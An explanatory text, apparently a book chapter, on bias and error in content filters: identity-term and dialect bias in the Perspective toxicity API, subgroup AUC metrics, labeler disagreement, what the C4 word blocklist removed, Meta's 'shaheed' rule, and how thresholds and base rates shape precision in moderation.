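A simple way to check for a shortcut is to change one word in a sentence and score it again. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a classifier's prediction would change if the text referred to a different identity. They report that toxicity classifiers judged "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

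The test is easy to run because it needs no toxicity labels. The tester only has to know that the two sentences deserve the same score. This limits the test to sentences where swapping the identity term shouldn't change the score. "That's so gay" is often an insult and "that's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. A classifier can also pass the test by giving both sentences the same wrong score.

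The tester must also choose which words to swap, and shortcuts can involve words that nobody would put on a list of identities. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) applies the same idea to celebrities' names. A toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" 0.80, "I hate Taylor Swift" 0.74 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. A site with a threshold of 0.75 would have removed the first two and left up the others.

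### AUC within and between groups

With labeled sentences, a tester can find out what kind of error a shortcut will cause. Dixon and colleagues had proposed a single score for each term but later found that it was misleading when groups had different shares of toxic comments. Borkan and colleagues replaced it with several measures. Three of them use AUC and divide the comments into a subgroup that mentions a given identity and a background of all other comments.

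Suppose a model scores eight comments as follows.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Subgroup: mentions "gay" | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 |

Overall, the model looks good. There are 16 ways to pair a harmless comment with a toxic one, and the toxic comment scores higher in 15 of them, for an AUC of 0.94. The three measures look at smaller sets of pairs:

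- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and toxic comments within the subgroup. All four pairs are in the right order, so it is 1.0.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments in the subgroup with toxic comments in the background. The harmless comment at 0.70 scores higher than the toxic one at 0.60, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.
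- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments in the subgroup with harmless ones in the background. It is 1.0.

A low BPSN AUC signals a risk of over-removal. In the example, any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comment at 0.60 also removes the harmless comment at 0.70. A low BNSP AUC signals a risk of missing toxic comments about the group. A low subgroup AUC means that the model can't distinguish abuse of the group from ordinary mentions of it, so even a separate threshold for the group won't help.

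The researchers applied these measures to the original Perspective model, TOXICITY@1, and to TOXICITY@6, a version Jigsaw had trained with the balancing method. They first tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, which they had made by inserting 50 identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]".

The table gives the BPSN AUC for six of the terms, along with another of their measures, the harmless-sentence gap, which compares harmless sentences containing the term only with other harmless sentences. The gap is 0 when sentences with the term score neither higher nor lower than the rest, and 0.5 when they always score higher.

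| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Harmless-sentence gap, version 1 | Harmless-sentence gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the first version of Perspective, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher for toxicity than a toxic sentence without the word in more than half of pairs. By the sixth version, this happened in about one pair in eleven. Results for "gay" improved less, and the same error still occurred in about one pair in six.

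The bias shrank but did not disappear. The gap among harmless sentences barely moved for "gay" and grew for "bisexual" and "black". A gap of 0.47 means a harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than another harmless sentence 97% of the time. A site with a high threshold might keep most of these sentences, but if it lowers the threshold to catch more abuse, they will be among the first harmless comments it removes.

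In both versions, the subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all six terms. The model could distinguish "I hate all gay people" from "I am a gay person", but it scored both too high.

### Real comments

Template sentences are simple, and the researchers had repaired the model with such identity terms in mind. Their second, harder test used 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a website commenting platform that shut down in 2017. Crowd workers rated every comment for toxicity and marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them, so the test also covered comments that refer to a group without using a listed word, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

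The skew that caused the trouble on Wikipedia also appeared here. Workers rated 8.0% of all comments as toxic, but 28.4% of those that mentioned homosexuality and 21.3% of those that mentioned transgender people. A model trained on these comments would thus have learned much the same shortcut, even though they came from a different website with different users.

Version 6 did better than version 1 for most identities on comments under 100 characters, the length at which Jigsaw had added most of its extra text. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Scores for comments about black and Asian people did not improve even when the comments were short, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about either group. The fix worked for the lengths and identities that the added text covered, with little sign that it generalized to others.

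The short comments also revealed a problem that the templates had not shown. Version 1's scores for toxic and harmless comments that mentioned homosexuality overlapped almost entirely, so no threshold would have separated them, even one chosen for this group alone.

A cruder repair can make over-removal worse. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), three Stanford students, balanced the Civil Comments data differently. They drew 50,000 training comments from each of four categories, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity. This made half of the training comments toxic, compared with 8% in the original data. Their two-layer neural network then wrongly flagged 11% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity, up from 3%, and 6% of other harmless comments, up from 1%.

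The model wrongly flagged far more comments in both groups, and the difference between the groups' false positive rates grew from two percentage points to five. Some people would still call the result fairer, because the ratio between those rates fell from three to one to less than two to one. Dixon and colleagues avoided these increases by keeping the toxic share of comments containing each term close to the natural rate.

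### When the labels themselves are in doubt

So far the labels have been mostly right. The next errors are harder to classify because reasonable people dispute the labels.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of how Perspective scored African American English, a set of varieties of English that many African Americans and some other people speak. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing to speakers of the dialect and the second isn't rude to them.

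To see where such scores come from, they examined two sets of tweets that other researchers had collected and crowd workers had labeled. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first set, of 24,783 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second, of about 100,000.

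They then trained a classifier on each set. The first wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5% of the non-abusive tweets in each group as "abusive". On tweets from other collections, the classifiers flagged those in African American English about twice as often as the others. They acknowledge that this last comparison assumes neither group's tweets are more offensive on average.

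These numbers don't yet show that the workers were wrong. The false positives are tweets that the workers had labeled inoffensive, so the classifier made errors that were not in the labels. A skewed sample could produce the same pattern, as it did with "gay". The tweets in the first set came from a search that started with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and workers labeled more than three-quarters of the tweets offensive.

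Sap and colleagues had three groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The control group received no extra information, the second group learned which dialect each tweet was probably in, and the third received instructions to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the control group answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group told about dialect and 30.1% for the group told to consider race. Because all three groups rated the same tweets, the choice of tweets cannot explain the drop.

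The experiment doesn't settle which answers are correct. Speakers of the dialect understand many of these phrases as harmless, which favors the lower figures. But workers who have just read a reminder about race may hold back because they don't want to seem prejudiced, a possibility raised in the paper. Even in the groups with extra information, nearly a third of the answers were "yes". The experiment does show that the labels depend on what the workers know about the author, and Perspective's raters did not have that information.

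### Who the labelers are

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found little reason to expect that hiring more black workers to label tweets in African American English would help much. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

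Beliefs made more difference than race, mainly in ratings of anti-black posts. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate these posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were also slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (0.09). Beliefs about tradition had a moderate effect on ratings of swearing (0.25). A platform's labels will therefore depend on the views of the people it employs to label posts, especially for the posts a hate speech policy is meant to catch.

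The researchers also compared the participants' ratings of the 571 posts with Perspective's scores. On anti-black posts, the API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of participants who scored low. These results don't show that the API is racist, because both correlations are weak, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. Jigsaw itself has published research finding that raters' identities significantly affect how they label comments about identity.

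*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger survey, in which 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately favored comments that Perspective scored in the disputed middle range, so agreement on ordinary traffic would be higher.

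With other traits held constant, the odds that a participant rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+ and 1.84 times as high for people who called religion very important to them. These two groups may well object to different comments. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who had often seen others harassed online. The researchers suggest these people may have become used to it.

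### Swearing

The API and its users seem to disagree most clearly about swearing. Kumar and colleagues found that only about half of the comments Perspective scored at 0.9 or higher were rated toxic by a majority of participants. When they read the 100 comments on which the API's score most exceeded the participants' ratings, they attributed 82 to swearing that the participants had not found toxic. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, and all five raters found it harmless. These were the most extreme cases, so the figure doesn't show how often people and the API disagree about swearing in general.

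The survey also looked at 100 comments that participants found much more toxic than the API did, and 39% of them were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Jiang and Vosoughi saw the same pattern in an audit of tweets from about 3,000 accounts in 2020. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91, while a tweet that called immigrants "invaders" scored 0.47. Scores differed significantly by age and race, which crowd workers had guessed from profiles, and Jiang and Vosoughi concluded that swearing explained much of the difference. Young people and speakers of some dialects swear more casually, so a filter that penalizes swearing affects them more, even though no one chose to target them.

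Both causes could contribute to the errors. Someone who swears on a Wikipedia talk page is probably angry at another editor, so a model trained on correctly labeled talk-page comments could still learn a shortcut that fails on Twitter. Consistent with this, the API scored one comment 0.93 when a swear word stood on its own but 0.21 when the writer ran the word into its neighbors, which suggests that the score depended more on the word than on the message. Training on labeled tweets with friendly swearing would help correct the shortcut. But some people, traditionalists more than others, find even friendly swearing offensive, and more tweets won't settle whether a site should remove it.

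All these measurements describe versions of the API from 2017 to 2021. Jigsaw retrained it without announcement and has since decided to close it. The dialect study found the same kind of bias in other classifiers, so the problem isn't limited to Perspective.

### What more data can repair

The repair was possible because almost everyone agrees that "I am a gay man" is harmless. Dixon and colleagues could add harmless passages, write template sentences with known answers, and check whether the scores had improved. The remaining work was to find the affected words and supply enough text for each one.

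No such check exists when labelers disagree because they read the policy differently. More labels from the same workers, answering the same question, would have taught the model to copy their opinions more closely without helping speakers of African American English. Averaging over more people would not help either, because an average still gives more weight to the larger group's view.

Someone has to choose which labels to use. A platform can tell workers about dialect, as Sap and colleagues did in their experiment, and accept that some readers will find the posts that stay up offensive. It can replace the question about "you" with guidelines that say whether friendly swearing is allowed. It can also leave the choice to readers. Kumar and colleagues found that giving each participant a personal threshold raised the API's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68, but they appear to have fitted and tested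 the thresholds on the same 20 ratings per person, which would inflate the gain. Thresholds for whole groups, such as people of the same age, raised accuracy much less.

A personal threshold makes sense for deciding which comments to show one reader, but a platform deciding whether to delete a post for everyone has to adopt one reading of its policy and relabel the data under it.

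## Keyword blocklists: what the C4 word list removed

A blocklist acts on a listed word whatever the rest of the text says. Its designers choose this shortcut deliberately, whereas a classifier that scores "I am a gay man" as toxic has learned a similar one by accident. The best-documented blocklist is the one Google researchers used to clean C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a huge collection of English web pages. Google used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models at the time.

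### From search suggestions to training data

The "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" was written to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, the suggestions that appear while a user types. It includes "porn", "sex" and several slurs. Wrongly including a word does little harm there, because a user can still type it in full.

C4's builders reused the list for a different purpose, filtering web text. They took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped lines that had fewer than three words or no final punctuation. They discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with placeholder text, and pages that a language detector was less than 99% sure were in English. They also deleted every page that contained any word on the list, with the stated aim of removing "offensive language".

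That phrase was the whole written policy. Nobody wrote guidelines, labeled a page or chose a threshold. The filter removed a page whether it used a listed word once in a footnote or in every line.

C4's builders published the scripts for making the corpus but not the corpus itself, and running the scripts costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt it and published versions with and without the word list applied. The two versions were otherwise processed the same way, so the difference between them is what the list removed. The researchers counted pages and tokens (words and punctuation marks), and the last row and column are calculated from their counts.

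| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list deleted about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones it kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in every 10,000 of ordinary writing is on the list, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of deletion and a page of 10,000 words has a 63% chance. Listed words are less evenly spread in real writing, and some of the long pages may have been erotic fiction. But a rule that deletes a page for a single listed word penalizes length, whether or not the page is offensive.

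Deleting only the sentences that contained a listed word would have removed much less text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to single sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They call it the Shutterstock list, after the stock-photo company that published it. The filter removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the mentions of named people, depending on the group. They counted mentions rather than tokens, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of C4's loss came from deleting a whole page for one listed word.

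### What was on the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues drew a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed. An algorithm sorted the pages into 50 clusters based on the words that were frequent in each page and rare elsewhere. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual and held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

Most of what the list removed was not pornography, though the other 69% was not necessarily harmless. The list also contains slurs, and the researchers characterized the clusters by topic without judging each page, so a cluster about politics may include plenty of abuse. But many listed words have ordinary uses. "Sex" appears in medical papers that report the sex of each patient, and in discussions of same-sex marriage. In the 2024 text, the listed words that Stranisci and Hardmeier matched most often were "dick", "sex",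 "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, and "nude" is a standard term in art.

Dodge and colleagues then asked whether the list hit some groups harder. They searched for 22 patterns of words about gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(mention and removed) / ( P(mention) × P(removed) ) ]

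PMI is zero when the list removes pages containing the word at the same rate as all other pages. If the list removes 8% of all pages but 24% of those containing some word, the ratio inside the brackets is 3 and the PMI is about 1.1. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI values, above words for races and ethnic groups.

A high PMI could just mean that a word is common in pornography, so the researchers read some of the removed pages, which they describe as a random sample of 50. Among pages mentioning "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, and among pages mentioning "gay", 36% were not. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages fit 50 pages for each word (11 and 18 pages). With samples this small, the true figures could plausibly lie between 13% and 35% for "lesbian" and between 24% and 50% for "gay".

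Measured against a policy of removing offensive or sexual pages, the list's precision was therefore about 0.78 on pages mentioning "lesbian" and 0.64 on pages mentioning "gay". Most of these removals were what the builders wanted, but a substantial minority were of ordinary writing about gay people, which a word list could not separate from the pages the policy targeted.

Later audits found a similar pattern for women. Stranisci and Hardmeier linked names in their sample to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters removed mentions of Western women who worked as pornographic actors more than mentions of those in any other occupation, so part of the gap comes from text that the list was meant to catch. The method covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata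 entry.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares the C4 list with three other filters, using 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These percentages are much higher than any removal rate because the sample excludes sentences that passed all four filters. A second word list, made up of racial and misogynist slurs, flagged 3.5% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 5.7% of those mentioning cisgender people, so which group loses more text depends on the words in the list.

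Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had filled the sample with sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). The 88.5% figure therefore shows that people often disagree with the filters in contested cases, but it isn't an error rate for the filters in general.

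### Dialect, and how much the list explains

Dodge and colleagues could not tell who had written each page and thought it would be wrong to guess, so they looked at the variety of English. They used a dialect detector that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on the race of the people living there. The detector estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a fourth, leftover category. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the most likely category.

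| Variety assigned by the detector | Pages the list removed | Share of filtered C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list deleted pages in African American English at almost seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English, but the dialect was already rare in C4 before filtering. It makes up 0.07% of the 365 million pages in the filtered corpus, or about 256,000 pages. If the list removed 42% of the pages in the dialect, there were about 440,000 before filtering, or 0.11% of the original 395 million pages.

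The list therefore cut the dialect from about 11 pages in 10,000 to about 7, but C4 would have contained very little of it even without the list. The remaining scarcity must have earlier causes, such as which websites Common Crawl visits and who publishes on them. The requirement that a language detector be 99% sure a page is English may also have removed some, but the comparison can't show this because the requirement applies to both versions.

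The dialect detector is another source of doubt because it was trained on tweets, which are very different from web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of the dialect, all with some training in linguistics, read 1,054 texts and look for its features. The readers found such features in 44.7% of the texts to which the detector gave a confidence score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it scored 0.9 or higher.

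Many of the wrongly identified pages were lists of search terms or names of musicians such as the rapper Lil Wayne. The detector seems to have learned to rely on words that go with the dialect on Twitter but may go with music sites and spam elsewhere on the web. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages the detector identified as African American English, many of which are not written in it. The rate for genuine pages might be higher or lower.

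There is better evidence for the direction of the effect. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". All 17 were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the word list than in the version without it. The list also changed the mix of features, and leaving out "is", the most common feature before filtering, became much less common afterward.

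They also ran the tweet-trained detector over 12 public corpora. The share of text it labeled as the dialect ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. Their human readers saw only texts from C4, so nobody has checked the other counts by hand. Even the least filtered of these corpora contains little text that the detector labels as the dialect, which again suggests that removing the word list would only partly solve the problem. Some of the text that gets in is also unrepresentative. Of the filtered C4 texts in which the readers found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker, including posts by companies imitating it to sell things.

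### Effects on models

Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would do badly on text by and about the groups whose pages the list had removed. They called this a direct consequence, but they did not train a model to check. One could test this by training the same model on C4 with and without the list applied, then comparing the two versions on tasks such as answering questions about same-sex marriage law.

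Studies of related filters make the prediction plausible. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and co-authors as evidence that filtering by identity terms can make a model work less well for the community concerned. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, cites a 2021 study by Welbl and co-authors for the finding that filtering can introduce bias into the models. The most relevant results on toxicity filters come from a 2024 study by Longpre and co-authors. According to Stranisci and colleagues, removing toxic text made models produce less unsafe text but lowered their scores on standard tests. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that it made models worse at recognizing toxicity. This makes sense because a model trained on little abusive text has few examples to learn from, and it makes such a model less suitable for moderation.

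None of this isolates the effect of C4's list. The effect is probably modest for the dialect, because the list reduced such pages in the training data from 11 in 10,000 to 7. It could be larger for medicine, or for long documents generally, because the list deleted a fifth of the text.

The newer audits provide much more evidence about what filters delete than about what models lose as a result. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English, but they did not train models on the filtered text. Neither did Stranisci and colleagues in 2026, though they cite Rathi and Radford's work from the same year, on filtering single tokens rather than whole documents, for the claim that removing medical text reduces a model's medical ability. The evidence that filtering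 changes what a model can do is more direct for subject knowledge, such as the hazardous biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, than for offensive language.

### Do newer corpora still use word lists?

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data. They found only three cases of filtering harmful text by word lists or other fixed rules: C4, the Falcon models and Google's Gemma. Gemma's report mentions "heuristics" in one sentence without describing them, so it is unclear whether Google used a word list. Four model families, including Gemma, used toxicity classifiers. The reports for ten others, among them GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering out harmful text.

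Outsiders can't say how common word lists are now, because the newest reports in the survey date from 2024 and developers have become less willing to publish their filters. The original list still affects some of the newer corpora that Deas and colleagues examined. These corpora include C4, so they lack the same 30 million pages unless their builders got them from somewhere else.

Replacing the list with a classifier changes the errors but doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Each of the three toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, far fewer than the C4 list. But all three removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men. The one used for the Dolma corpus was trained on comments labeled for Jigsaw, the company behind the Perspective API.

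### Health pages on library computers

Libraries and schools had the same problem when they installed software to block pornography. In 2002 Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues tested seven such products in a study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research charity. They ran 24 searches on health topics and 6 for pornography, as a teenager might, and recorded which of the resulting sites each product blocked at different settings.

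| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest caught only four more pornographic sites in every hundred, but blocked about seventeen times as many health sites. Even at the loosest setting, where the average was 1.4%, the products blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some search terms about sexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A teenager looking up safe sex would therefore have run into the filter much more often than one looking up diabetes.

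Nearly two decades before C4, the study found over-removal in the same subjects. It is an imperfect test of keyword filters, because such filtering products relied largely on their makers' categorized lists of websites.

### "Shaheed"

A word can also mislead when human reviewers apply the rule and the rule requires more than the word's presence. "Shaheed" is an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of people and groups it considers dangerous, including terrorists, and used to forbid praising them. Since "martyr" is usually a compliment in English, Meta decided that calling a listed person "shaheed" was always praise. In its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), Meta stresses that it did not remove the word on its own, or when it referred to someone not on the list.

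In 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds to review its moderation, whether to keep the rule. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) explains that people also use "shaheed" for someone who dies in an accident, for a victim of violence or a natural disaster, and as a first name. Meta's policy made exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but the company did not apply them to this word. A news outlet that reported the death of a listed man could lose its post and receive a severe "strike" against its account, and the public rules did not explain why.

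The harm was large because the word is common. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, and conceded that the rule might be removing a significant amount of speech not meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers.

Here the drift arose in the guidelines. The written policy forbade praise, but the guidelines had reviewers check whether a post used a certain word instead of whether it praised someone. Meta had suspected this since 2020, when it began reviewing the rule, but the people it consulted could not agree on a replacement. Meta also worried that reviewers could not apply a subtler rule to so many posts.

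The Board recommended a narrower rule that reviewers could still check by looking at the post. Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks some other rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. The exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would still apply. Meta had suggested six signals. It tested the Board's three on real posts from the markets where the word is most common, concluded that they caught the most potentially harmful content, and in July 2024 agreed to adopt the recommendation in full.

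Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that, after the change, the Board's researchers counted 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The old rule seems to have suppressed a good deal of widely read speech, although events in the news could also have raised the count. The figure doesn't measure how many of the extra posts praised terrorists. The campaign group CyberWell feared such praise, warning in *Shaheed* (2024) that a looser rule would promote violent content and urging Meta to spend more on enforcing its other rules. Counterterrorism experts the Board consulted pointed out that there was no evidence that using the word this way causes violence.

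### When a word list is good enough

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build training corpora from the web, because listed words can be harmless, while hateful or lewd writing often contains none of them. But word lists have advantages, and the researchers' own work depended on one of those advantages.

Checking every page of a snapshot with over a trillion tokens against a list of a few hundred words takes very little computing. The list is also easy to inspect, because anyone can read it and, with a copy of the corpus, find out exactly which pages each word removed. Dodge and colleagues could separate the list's effect from everything else because the rule was public and simple, which nobody can do for a filter that a company describes in one sentence. But a reader can't tell from the list alone that it will remove a fifth of the text.

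A word list almost never misses a listed word in its listed spelling, but it can still miss violations. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 list, as its users intended, removed many texts that their readers thought inappropriate for a language model to produce. But the readers still judged 28.9% of the remaining African American English texts inappropriate, and many of these contained listed words in altered spellings, such as "fuk", or with letters replaced by asterisks. That percentage is uncertain because the readers agreed with each other only slightly on what was inappropriate. Violations can also pass without disguised spellings. In the 2026 audit, an advertisement for webcam sex performers passed all four filters.

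The list suited its original job of filtering search suggestions. A suggestion is only a few words long, so ignoring context does little harm. If the filter blocks one by mistake, the user types a few more characters. The search engine chooses which suggestions to show, so nobody gains much by misspelling a word to get past the filter. None of this is true of a web page in a training corpus, where a single match removes hundreds or thousands of words and no reader is there to complain.

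Word lists also work well for terms with only one use. The exact title of a banned video or the web address of a known scam seldom appears in harmless text, except in reports about it. "Sex" and "shaheed" are poor fits because they are very common and most of their uses are harmless. One test before adding a word is to read 100 random passages that contain it and count how many the policy forbids. A word that fails this test may still be useful together with other evidence, as the Board recommended for "shaheed".

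The other good use is as a first stage, where a match sends a page to a slower, more careful check. A page flagged for an innocent word then takes some computing or a reviewer's time but is kept. With C4's list, the second check would have covered 30 million pages instead of 395 million. Some filters for dangerous biology use keywords this way. This arrangement can recover the medical papers but can't catch the disguised or euphemistic pages, because a page with no listed word never reaches the second check. The first-stage list should therefore be broad, including many words that would be poor grounds for deletion.

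## Thresholds, appeals and retraining: how a filter behaves in operation

A classifier needs a threshold, which affects how many harmless posts the platform removes. The platform can change that threshold overnight without editing its written policy. A word list has no such setting once its words are chosen, because a page either contains one of them or doesn't.

### Why the policy doesn't set the threshold

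A written policy defines which posts are forbidden, but not how sure the platform must be before it deletes one. Criminal courts have a separate rule for this, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Platforms' public policies generally have no equivalent, so the people who run the classifier set the standard when they choose its threshold.

Adding a rule such as "delete a post when we are 90% sure" wouldn't be enough, because a score of 0.9 seldom means a 90% chance of a violation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) explains that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose that nine in ten comments scoring 0.9 in that set were toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1, so only about one in twelve comments scoring 0.9 would be toxic.

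The same threshold can also treat similar posts differently. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and co-authors in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Almost any single threshold would delete the English insult and keep the Hindi one. No threshold helps if the score measures something other than what the policy forbids. Gervais and co-authors compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgments of which tweets were uncivil. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

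### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 1% of which violate its policy. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged posts are violations, so the precision is about 15%.

The general formula uses the recall R, the false positive rate f (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) and the base rate π (the share of all posts that violate the policy):

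precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

The same classifier would have a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the posts were violations. Only the posts it receives differ between the two cases.

Raising the threshold lowers both R and f by amounts that depend on the classifier. The values in the lower two rows of this table are invented but plausible.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Misses | Precision |
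|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Middle | 75% | 1% | 7,500 | 9,900 | 2,500 | 43% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 990 | 4,000 | 86% |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one spares 48,510 harmless posts but misses 3,000 more violations, or about 16 posts spared for each extra miss. Most people would probably accept that exchange for rude remarks but hesitate for death threats, so a platform whose policy forbids both has good reason to set a different threshold for each.

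The Bluesky study shows how the base rate affects precision. Majumdar and colleagues gave several AI models Bluesky's full policy and tested them on 1,000 posts that the platform had already labeled and 1,000 random ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.88 on the labeled posts and 0.55 on the random ones. Its precision was higher on the labeled posts because 83.7% of them were unsafe, which left few harmless posts to flag by mistake. The published figures suggest that it wrongly flagged a much larger share of the harmless posts in the labeled set, about 110 of 163, than in the random set, about 15 of 973. The gap in precision is too large to be only noise, even with so few unsafe posts in the random sample.

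### Three bands and the people in the middle

Platforms often use two thresholds, as in TSPA's illustration. If the platform in the example removed everything above the high threshold, sent everything between the low and high thresholds to reviewers and left the rest alone, the million posts would divide as follows:

- automatic removal: 6,990 posts, of which 6,000 are violations;
- human review: 51,510 posts, of which 3,000 are violations;
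- no action: 941,500 posts, of which 1,000 are violations.

At ten seconds a post, the pace the Guardian reported at Facebook, reviewing the middle band would take 143 hours, and only about one post in seventeen would be a violation. Starting the review band at the middle threshold would cut this to 29 hours but leave 1,500 more violations up without review. The lower threshold therefore depends partly on how many reviewers the company employs.

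Software can also shorten the review queue. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company uses language models to take posts out of the queue when it is highly confident that they break no rule. This leaves reviewers more time for harder cases, but they don't see any violation the software clears by mistake.

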